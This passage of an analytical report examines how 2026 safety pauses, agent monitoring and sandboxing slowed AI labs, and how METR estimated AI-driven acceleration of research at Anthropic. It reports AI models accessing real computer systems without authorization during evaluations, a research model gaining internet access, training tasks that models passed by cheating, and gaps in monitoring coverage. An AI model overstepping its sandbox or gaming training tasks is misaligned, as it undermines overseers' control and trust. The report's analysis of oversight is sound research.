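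These figures also start from a reduced level because reinforcement learning had already fallen sharply in July. Most of the Astra compute between 20 July and 6 August went to testing the new safety and security measures, so Astra's normal share may not have been a quarter, and part of the 59.2% was probably safety testing rather than ordinary research.

The July shutdown was more disruptive because it affected a service that many projects shared. Researchers could not avoid it by switching models, whereas in August they could work on a less capable one. A lab can therefore limit disruption by restricting only the models that need it, provided that its systems can treat those models separately. Research that a weaker model cannot support, such as an experiment on how Astra itself behaves, still has to wait.

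### Monitoring as a running cost

Isolation takes work mostly when it is being built, but monitoring uses compute for as long as agents run. OpenAI estimates that its new monitors add roughly 20% to the compute used by the inference they monitor. If a job is all monitored inference, the same chips can do about 17% less work, because 1/1.2 is 0.83. If monitored inference uses half of the job's compute, they can do about 9% less. The monitors cover all reinforcement learning and evaluations that involve tools, for models at least as capable as OpenAI's Sol.

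When the monitors find a likely violation of a critical security boundary, OpenAI alerts its safety, security and research teams. The teams are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm. This rule is sensible for a dangerous model, but an ambiguous alert can stop a large run even when nothing is wrong.

Anthropic has published more about how often its monitors intervene. Mint reports that in August 2026, a monitor checked every action by the roughly 30,000 agents mentioned earlier before they carried it out. The company analysed more than a billion decisions that month and blocked about one in 47,000.

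That comes to at least 21,000 blocked decisions in the month, or almost 700 a day. If all of them came from those 30,000 agents, each agent would have made about 1,100 decisions a day and had one blocked roughly every six weeks. The checks usually take seconds. At two seconds per check, an agent working around the clock would spend about 36 minutes a day waiting, or 2.5% of its time.

A second system checks agents' work afterwards and flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review. People review around 50 of these each week. Business Today reports that the system flags one to two transcripts per 1,000, which implies that people see about one in every one to two million. If each case took four hours to investigate, five full-time staff could handle the 50 cases.

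So monitoring slowed Anthropic's researchers only slightly in August. But the figures don't show how well it worked, because a monitor that missed most dangerous actions would also block very few. They also don't show how many of the blocked actions were harmless. Monitoring can also cover less than it seems to. CNA's *AI safety group METR finds flaws in OpenAI’s internal monitoring system* reports METR's estimate that only 75 to 94% of internal agent traffic from OpenAI's stronger models was eligible for monitoring. Monitoring the rest would use more compute.

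People can also weaken the system by dismissing its warnings. Anthropic found that reviewers had sometimes treated flags on training environments as false alarms and left flawed environments in use too long.

### How the pauses of 2026 ended

Pauses in training and internal use directly delay adoption, because researchers can't use a model that the lab has paused or not yet trained.

| Lab and start | What stopped | Length | What happened next |
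|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, April | Changes to production training environments | About a month | Anthropic rebuilt the system and its review process |
| OpenAI, summer | Reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for deployment | Two weeks | Many Astra jobs were still paused on 18 August |
| Anthropic, summer | Higher-risk training environments for unreleased models | Several weeks | Most training had resumed by 31 August |
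| OpenAI, 20 September | Training and internal use of its most capable models | 11 days | Work resumed on 1 October |
| Anthropic, November | Pre-training of its next flagship model | At least six weeks | Anthropic plans to start in January |

Anthropic's April freeze was partly for quality control. A training environment is a set of tasks with a way of scoring the model's attempts, and Anthropic was producing environments faster than it could check them. During the freeze it found problems in more than 10% of those in use, including broken tasks and tasks that a model could pass by cheating. Fixing them probably made later training more productive as well as safer, which would offset some of the month's lost work.

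The company also moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy in the spring, and took some researchers off training to help. Each team had to meet strict criteria before returning to its old work, and most had done so by early summer. At the average staff cost given earlier, 150 people cost about $15 million a month.

In the summer, Anthropic paused higher-risk training environments after discovering that Claude models had accessed real computer systems without authorization during evaluations. The company told Axios that the pauses gave it time to add real-time monitoring and strengthen its sandboxes (*Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions*, 2026). At the end of August, some environments were still paused pending human review, and others pending a better monitor.

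OpenAI's 11-day pause in September followed an incident in which a research model gained limited internet access. The company had teams of agents search for weaknesses in its research systems and repaired those they found. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings* reports that reinforcement learning and internal use of frontier models resumed on 1 October. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) adds that training resumed with internet access barred, which meant researchers returned to a more restricted environment.

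The delay Anthropic announced in November was different because no incident had caused it. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports that Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, wanted stronger safeguards before pre-training the next flagship model. Dozens of engineers had already moved from improving capabilities to safety and related work, and more than 100 other employees were following. Smaller experiments continued, but Amodei expected them to make up for only part of the delay. He said the company would extend the delay if security had not improved enough by January.

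### A lasting brake or a one-time cost

Much of the work in 2026 looks like catching up. OpenAI concluded in its technical report on the Hugging Face incident that the guardrails it already used in its products would have flagged the agents' behaviour as unsafe. The company therefore had at least some of the necessary protection but had not applied it to that research. Once a lab has closed such gaps, it doesn't have to close them again for every model. Agents can also do much of the testing and repair, as they did at OpenAI in September.

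On the other hand, stronger models can require stronger safeguards even when nothing has gone wrong. Evidence about Astra's capabilities was enough to trigger the August limits, and Anthropic's November delay was also in anticipation of a more capable model. Anthropic says it becomes harder to improve monitoring and reduce cheating in training as models advance. If monitors have to become as capable as the agents they watch, their share of compute could rise well above 20%.

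Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, argues in Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) that a pause should give a lab "enough time" to meet a reasonable safety standard and need not have a fixed length. A lab that has prepared well may need only a few days, while one whose next model is much more dangerous than expected may need months. Axios notes that market pressure will also affect how long labs wait, so a short pause doesn't prove that the safeguards were ready.

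Even a delay that occurs only once per model can keep slowing a lab down. Suppose a lab pauses frontier training for two weeks with each new model. If a model arrives every 26 weeks, the lab loses about 8% of its training time. If one arrives every six weeks, it loses a third. As models arrived faster, the lab would have to install safeguards more quickly to keep that share from growing.

So far, the pauses have not stopped rapid progress. The Indian Express reports that Anthropic completed training runs for its three unreleased models in July, August–September and September–October, the same months in which it was restricting some training. The doubled pace that METR found at Anthropic doesn't show that safeguards barely slowed progress, since it might have been faster without them, and Anthropic redacted METR's analysis of possible bottlenecks, as thezvi notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating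 Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. OpenAI postponed GPT-6.1 Astra to meet its safety criteria, but Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026) reports that it released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November.

The evidence for 2026 fits a large one-time burden of catching up on safeguards, plus a smaller ongoing one, better than it fits a burden that is already growing. However, five pauses at two labs are too few to show a trend, and the November delay is a reason to expect further disruption even after labs close the first gaps. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes tracking whether oversight can keep pace as AI research accelerates. To measure the burden of oversight, a lab could also record how long researchers wait before they can use each new model for ordinary work, and what share of compute goes to monitoring it. If both numbers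 rose over several generations of models, safeguards would be a growing burden, whereas a shrinking wait and a steady share would mean that the lab had already done most of the catch-up work.

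## From individual speed-ups to the pace of the whole lab

An agent that saves a researcher ten hours a week helps the lab only if those hours lead to better models. She may instead spend them waiting for chips, correcting the agent or testing ideas that fail. Uplift is how many times more a person produces with AI than without it. It can therefore be much larger than the increase in the lab-wide pace, the rate at which the lab's models improve. The best evidence on both comes from Anthropic, because METR's November assessment was designed to measure the pace and also included what staff said about their own work.

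### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports that the team was equivalent to two and a half full-time people and held about fifteen interviews. According to passages thezvi quotes, Anthropic shared benchmark scores for unreleased models, records of training compute and algorithmic efficiency, headcounts, staff surveys, code volumes and spending on agents. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) adds that METR did not ask to try the unreleased models itself.

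METR's main published measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

METR's overall judgement also draws on evidence that Anthropic redacted. Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised if the true multiple were near 1.3 or 3. METR's best guess is that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, mostly by assisting researchers. AI working on its own could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training, although researchers described early signs that this might change.

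METR saw no evidence that algorithms, training compute, compute for experiments or data would seriously limit progress in the next 12 months. It has little confidence in this, because its view of the bottlenecks changed several times as it got more detailed information. These four limits don't include review queues, permissions or management, so the finding is not direct evidence that those obstacles are small. But if the pace really doubled, those obstacles were too weak to cancel the gains.

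Some details of the process affect how much to trust the result. Bot Mutiny reports that Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides compute between capabilities and safety before METR reached a conclusion. A member of METR's team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work. METR took no payment but used free tokens from Anthropic.

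### How firm the doubling is

The interval of 1.5 to 2.8 is narrower than the real uncertainty. Brinsa explains that it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score and ignores the choice of models. The result also depends on assumptions about how difficult the benchmark tasks are, since nobody can observe difficulty directly. Under different assumptions, METR's estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well. However, Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, reports that almost every version still came out at around two. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build better successors.)

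*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that the estimate fell to 1.4 when METR included models from other labs. METR suggests two possible reasons. The index may have understated Anthropic's earlier progress, which would mean the true acceleration is smaller than 1.9. Or Anthropic's models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models, which would make Anthropic's recent progress look too slow in the comparison.

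The philosopher Toby Ord also arrives at 1.4, but by a different argument. According to Rodriguez, Ord objects that Mythos came from a much bigger training run than earlier models, and that such runs usually bring a one-time jump in ability. Once he allows for the jump, the remaining trend is only about 1.4 times as steep. Scores continued to rise quickly in the unreleased models that followed Mythos, which is evidence against this reading. But Anthropic finished training those models between July and October, so the evidence covers only a few months.

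The economist Karthik Tadepalli expected to cast doubt on part of METR's result, but checking it with public data convinced him. Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, defends METR for a different reason, which is that the test scores were only the part of its evidence that readers could see. METR says the redacted evidence made it take the doubling more seriously. This is some reason to believe the result, but outsiders can't tell how strong the hidden evidence is, and METR's own staff disagreed about it.

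The index also covers mostly tasks that software or a language model can grade. Agents have done best on such tasks, so progress on open-ended work may have accelerated less. The index could also understate acceleration. METR notes that scores on mathematics benchmarks have not accelerated much, even though models have started to solve problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for decades. Its list of possible errors, which uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran* reprints in German, includes evidence that growth in AECI has sometimes understated growth in real-world effects.

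### How much of it comes from AI

METR confidently ruled out training compute as one rival explanation for why progress sped up, because Anthropic's training compute is growing no faster than before. The published finding leaves open whether compute for experiments grew faster.

Hiring is another possible explanation. One employee told METR that it was probably the biggest factor, and Anthropic's headcount grew by about 170% in the year to September 2026. But headcount had already been growing at an annual rate of about 165% in the first nine months of 2025. If ideas get harder to find over time, a lab needs a growing workforce just to maintain its pace, and a faster-growing one to speed up. Anthropic's growth rate barely changed. This comparison is rough because total headcount includes many new employees who don't do research, and Anthropic may have hired unusually good researchers in 2026.

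The case for AI as the main cause rests partly on timing. According to Rodriguez, the acceleration seems to begin around October 2025, about when Claude could first write code by itself for hours. But METR thinks other factors probably played a large role in late 2025, and that AI's share has grown since. Researchers also described a change in what they try. One said people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and now they test far more ideas. Even so, Anthropic's staff had no consensus on how much of the acceleration came from AI, and readers cannot see most of the reasoning behind METR's 80%.

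If AI accounts for 80% of the increase in pace, then AI alone would have raised it to

1 + 0.8 × (1.9 − 1) = 1.72 times the old rate.

With Ord's 1.4, the result would be 1.32.

### From "not yet" to "crossed"

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for handling dangerous capabilities, gives a doubling in the pace of progress a formal meaning. Cotra (2026) summarizes the July 2026 version in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Anthropic crosses a threshold when it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and can plausibly attribute that pace to automation. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the unredacted report.

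Anthropic's account of its position changed several times in 2026. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that Anthropic's February risk report relied substantially on unpublished evidence, including internal monitoring for signs of acceleration. METR judged in May that the report did not adequately support its own conclusion.

Anthropic acknowledged in its public August risk report that AI had produced a considerable speed-up, but "not yet" a twofold one. According to Brinsa, a private version gave a central estimate just below twofold, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low. But Anthropic also wrote in the private version that the company's overall speed-up was plausibly more than twofold. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a 1.97-fold speed-up.

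The public statement was literally consistent with an estimate of 1.97, but that estimate was too close to the threshold to show which side Anthropic was on. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* quotes METR's judgement that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring". In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that its models as of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

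Anthropic also published estimates of the acceleration in its system cards, the documents that describe its tests of new models. According to thezvi, it estimated at least 1.5 in the September card for Claude Opus 5.5 and about 1.7 in a card for a Haiku model. In early November, the company wrote in its prospectus that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. ETV Bharat reports that on 5 November McCandlish promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis in the coming weeks, including where it stood against the policy. Rodriguez writes that Anthropic said in a later filing that it had crossed the threshold, based on both its current pace and what it expected from its next models. The company said it was evaluating the implications.

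### What staff say about their own speed

Staff report much larger gains than METR finds for the whole company, and their estimates have risen with each new group of models.

| Source | Who answered | Reported gain |
|---|---|---|
| An earlier Anthropic system card | Heavy users | 2 times at the median, over 3 times on average |
| Poll, March 2026 | 130 research staff | About 4 times |
| Informal reports, mid-2026 | Users of Mythos 5 | About 6 times |
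| Informal polls, October 2026 | Users of the most capable internal model | About 12 times |

The figures from the earlier system card come from a thread that wunan quotes in *wunan's shortform* on the forum LessWrong. The figure for Mythos 5 follows from a report in The Indian Express that the October average was double what staff had said a few months earlier.

Each figure in the rise from 2 to 12 comes from a different group and a different question, so the rise is not a clean trend. The October polls were especially informal. Staff voted in Slack with emoji reactions, and METR treated the result as very loose evidence. An average can also hide wide differences. If nine people report a gain of 4 times and a tenth reports 84 times, the average is 12.

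People are also poor judges of how much AI helps them. In METR's 2025 trial, developers believed AI had sped them up when it had slowed them down. In its May review, METR gave Anthropic's survey little weight, partly because METR's earlier research had found that calibrated answers are hard to get. Better agents probably speed most researchers up by now, but they don't make people better at estimating how long a task would have taken without them.

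A sincere answer can also overstate a researcher's contribution. Suppose a researcher used to test one idea a day and now tests ten. She may reasonably report that she is ten times as productive, but if most of the ten are ideas she would earlier have rejected as unpromising, her output of good ideas has grown much less.

### How a twelvefold gain can yield a 1.7-fold pace

Amdahl's law gives the simplest way to relate the two numbers. If AI makes a fraction *f* of the work *k* times as fast and leaves the rest unchanged, the whole process becomes faster by a factor of

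*S* = 1 / (1 − *f* + *f*/*k*).

A twelvefold speed-up on 45% of the work gives an overall speed-up of 1 / (0.55 + 0.0375), or about 1.7. Even infinitely fast agents helping with the same 45% would raise this only to 1.82. Doubling the speed-up on that work from 6 to 12, as staff reported between Mythos 5 and the newest model, raises the overall speed-up from 1.60 to 1.70. So staff could be right that their productivity has doubled, even though the company's pace of progress has barely changed.

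Staff were estimating the gain across all their own work, so the 55% that the calculation treats as unaffected would have to be time when nobody's work limits progress, such as waiting for a training run. Alternatively, staff may have been thinking of the tasks Claude does best. In either case, the calculation doesn't show that agents help with 45% of Anthropic's research.

Cotra uses a different model, in which a large gap is normal. She attributes progress in capabilities to training compute and better algorithms. If each used to supply half the progress and compute keeps growing as before, algorithms have to improve three times as fast to double the overall pace. If algorithms used to supply two-thirds, they have to improve 2.5 times as fast.

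Finding better algorithms takes both researchers' labour and compute for experiments. If the two are equally important and the amount of compute doesn't increase, the speed-up in labour has to be the square of the speed-up in algorithms. Tripling the rate at which algorithms improve would therefore take nine times as much effective labour. Allowing for uncertainty about the numbers, Cotra estimates roughly four to nine times as much.

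She then raises her estimate to about ten because faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner. The number of human researchers keeps growing at about its old rate, so the help from AI has to keep increasing to hold progress at its new pace. An estimate of ten means that each researcher would have to work as if they had ten days for every one that passes. Hiring nine more people per researcher would achieve less, because they would duplicate work and have to coordinate. She notes that ten is surprisingly close to the twelvefold gain that staff report.

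In the version where algorithms and training compute used to contribute equally, an AI-driven pace of *P* requires a labour speed-up of

*U* = (2*P* − 1)²,

before any allowance for ideas getting harder to find. The two models give very different answers for the range of paces that METR considers possible.

| Overall pace | Pace due to AI, at 80% of the increase | Share of work sped up 12 times, by Amdahl's law | Labour speed-up needed in the second model |
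|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 1.24 | 21% | 2.2 times |
| 1.4 | 1.32 | 26% | 2.7 times |
| 1.9 | 1.72 | 46% | 6 times |
| 3 | 2.6 | 67% | 18 times |

Under the second model, METR's central figure requires a sixfold speed-up in labour, half the twelvefold speed-up that staff report. The remaining factor of two could come from exaggeration, ideas being harder to find, or time lost to poor organization. If the overall pace were 3, even a true twelvefold gain would be too small to explain it. The difference between 12 and 1.7 therefore does not measure organizational friction, since one plausible model accounts for nearly all of it.

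Besides friction, scarce compute or agents that produce a lot of low-value work could keep individual gains from speeding up the whole lab. Weak judgement could too, if agents run experiments quickly but choose poor ones, or if researchers cannot tell which results to build on.

### What eight times as much code implies

Uplift can also be estimated from code output instead of self-reports, but this requires assumptions about the code. Thomas Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, asked what the eightfold rise in merged code at Anthropic implies about researchers' total output. If each line of code was as good and as concise as before 2025, all of his economic models put the uplift from coding agents alone at more than two times. He says that this is his own opinion, that others at METR disagree, and that Claude checked the mathematics but no second person did.

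The reasoning depends on how well code can substitute for other work. Suppose a researcher spends half her time coding and half on everything else, and each project needs fixed amounts of both. If coding became instant, she could spend all her time on the other work and finish twice as many projects, which would require only twice as much code. For her code output to rise eightfold, either coding must have taken up at least seven-eighths of her time, or she must be able to put extra code to use without a matching amount of other work.

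If extra code can partly substitute for other work, the gain in research is smaller than the gain in code. Suppose, for example, that research output depends equally on code and other work, combined as Cotra's model combines labour and compute. Eight times as much code, with everything else unchanged, would then multiply output by the square root of 8, or about 2.8. If code had a third of the weight, output would double.

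Both estimates fall if the extra code is less useful. One reader of Kwa's analysis argued that when code is easier to produce, people can test more product ideas but are no more likely to find a good one. If half of the additional code contributes nothing, the amount of useful code has risen 4.5-fold, and the estimates drop to about 2.1 and 1.7. Kwa's result therefore depends on the quality of the code, which nobody outside Anthropic can check. It also concerns researchers' output, and if compute is scarce, even an uplift of more than two would raise the pace of the whole lab by a smaller factor.

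### Separating adoption delay from other limits

A lab could tell these explanations apart by changing one thing at a time. If adoption is the main limit, gains should keep growing for months after the model stops changing, as people learn to use it and rebuild their tools. If the main limit is compute or the model's weak judgement, gains should stop growing, so a lab would need another test to distinguish between those two.

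| What mainly limits the gain | Same model for six more months | More compute for experiments | Better tests, permissions and procedures | Better model, same procedures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow adoption | Keeps growing | Little change | Grows | May grow, but much of the benefit goes unused |
| Scarce compute | Little change | Grows | Little change | Grows if the model chooses better experiments |
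| Weak judgement in the agents | Little change | More experiments, few more useful results | Little change | Grows |

Suppose several teams keep the same model and compute for six months. In the first month, they finish comparable experiments 1.5 times as fast as they would without AI. If that speed-up has risen to 2 times by the sixth month, learning to use the model has made the teams a third faster. If it is still 1.5 times, waiting longer won't help, and the lab should look at compute or the model.

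The lab should measure how well it uses a fixed model by comparing performance on similar tasks, not by how quickly the models it trains improve. By Cotra's reasoning, a constant uplift supports a faster pace only for a while, because ideas get harder to find. A lab could therefore get steadily better at using a fixed model while its overall progress slowed.

Few labs would give up a better model for six months, but they could go back to an old one for a week. If a team now does more with last year's model than it did when that model was new, on similar tasks with similar compute, the improvement comes from the people and their tools. OpenAI's restrictions in August created a natural version of this test by moving much of the company's research from Astra to less capable models. The company could measure how much it had learned by comparing researchers' success rates with those models after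 the restrictions to their rates when the models first arrived. It would have to allow for the new security limits, which slowed some work.

Ordinary variation in how long tasks take makes such tests harder to interpret. If the standard deviation of task times equals their average, a lab needs about 175 tasks in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a 30% difference, and about 1,600 to detect a 10% difference. Researchers who launch hundreds of experiments could supply that many tasks within weeks. Anthropic trains only a few new models a year, so its benchmark index could never distinguish between the explanations this way.

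A lab could measure how much self-reports exaggerate by asking researchers how long they expect each task to take, then randomly withholding agents on some tasks and timing the work with and without them. If researchers report a twelvefold speed-up and the measured one is fourfold, most of the speed-up that seemed to be lost between the individual and the lab never existed. The lab could check for low-value work by having experts rate a sample of experiments without knowing which ones an agent had proposed, then recording which experiments changed the next model.

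Some routine records would help even without experiments. Chan and colleagues, who proposed tracking oversight, also suggest tracking how researchers divide their time and how a lab splits its research spending between labour and capital. If agents cut coding from half of a researcher's week to a tenth, time records would show how she uses the freed hours. Long waits for chips would suggest a compute limit, while long waits for permissions or reviewers would suggest an adoption limit. If she spends the time repairing agents' experiments, the lab probably needs a better model or more selective delegation.
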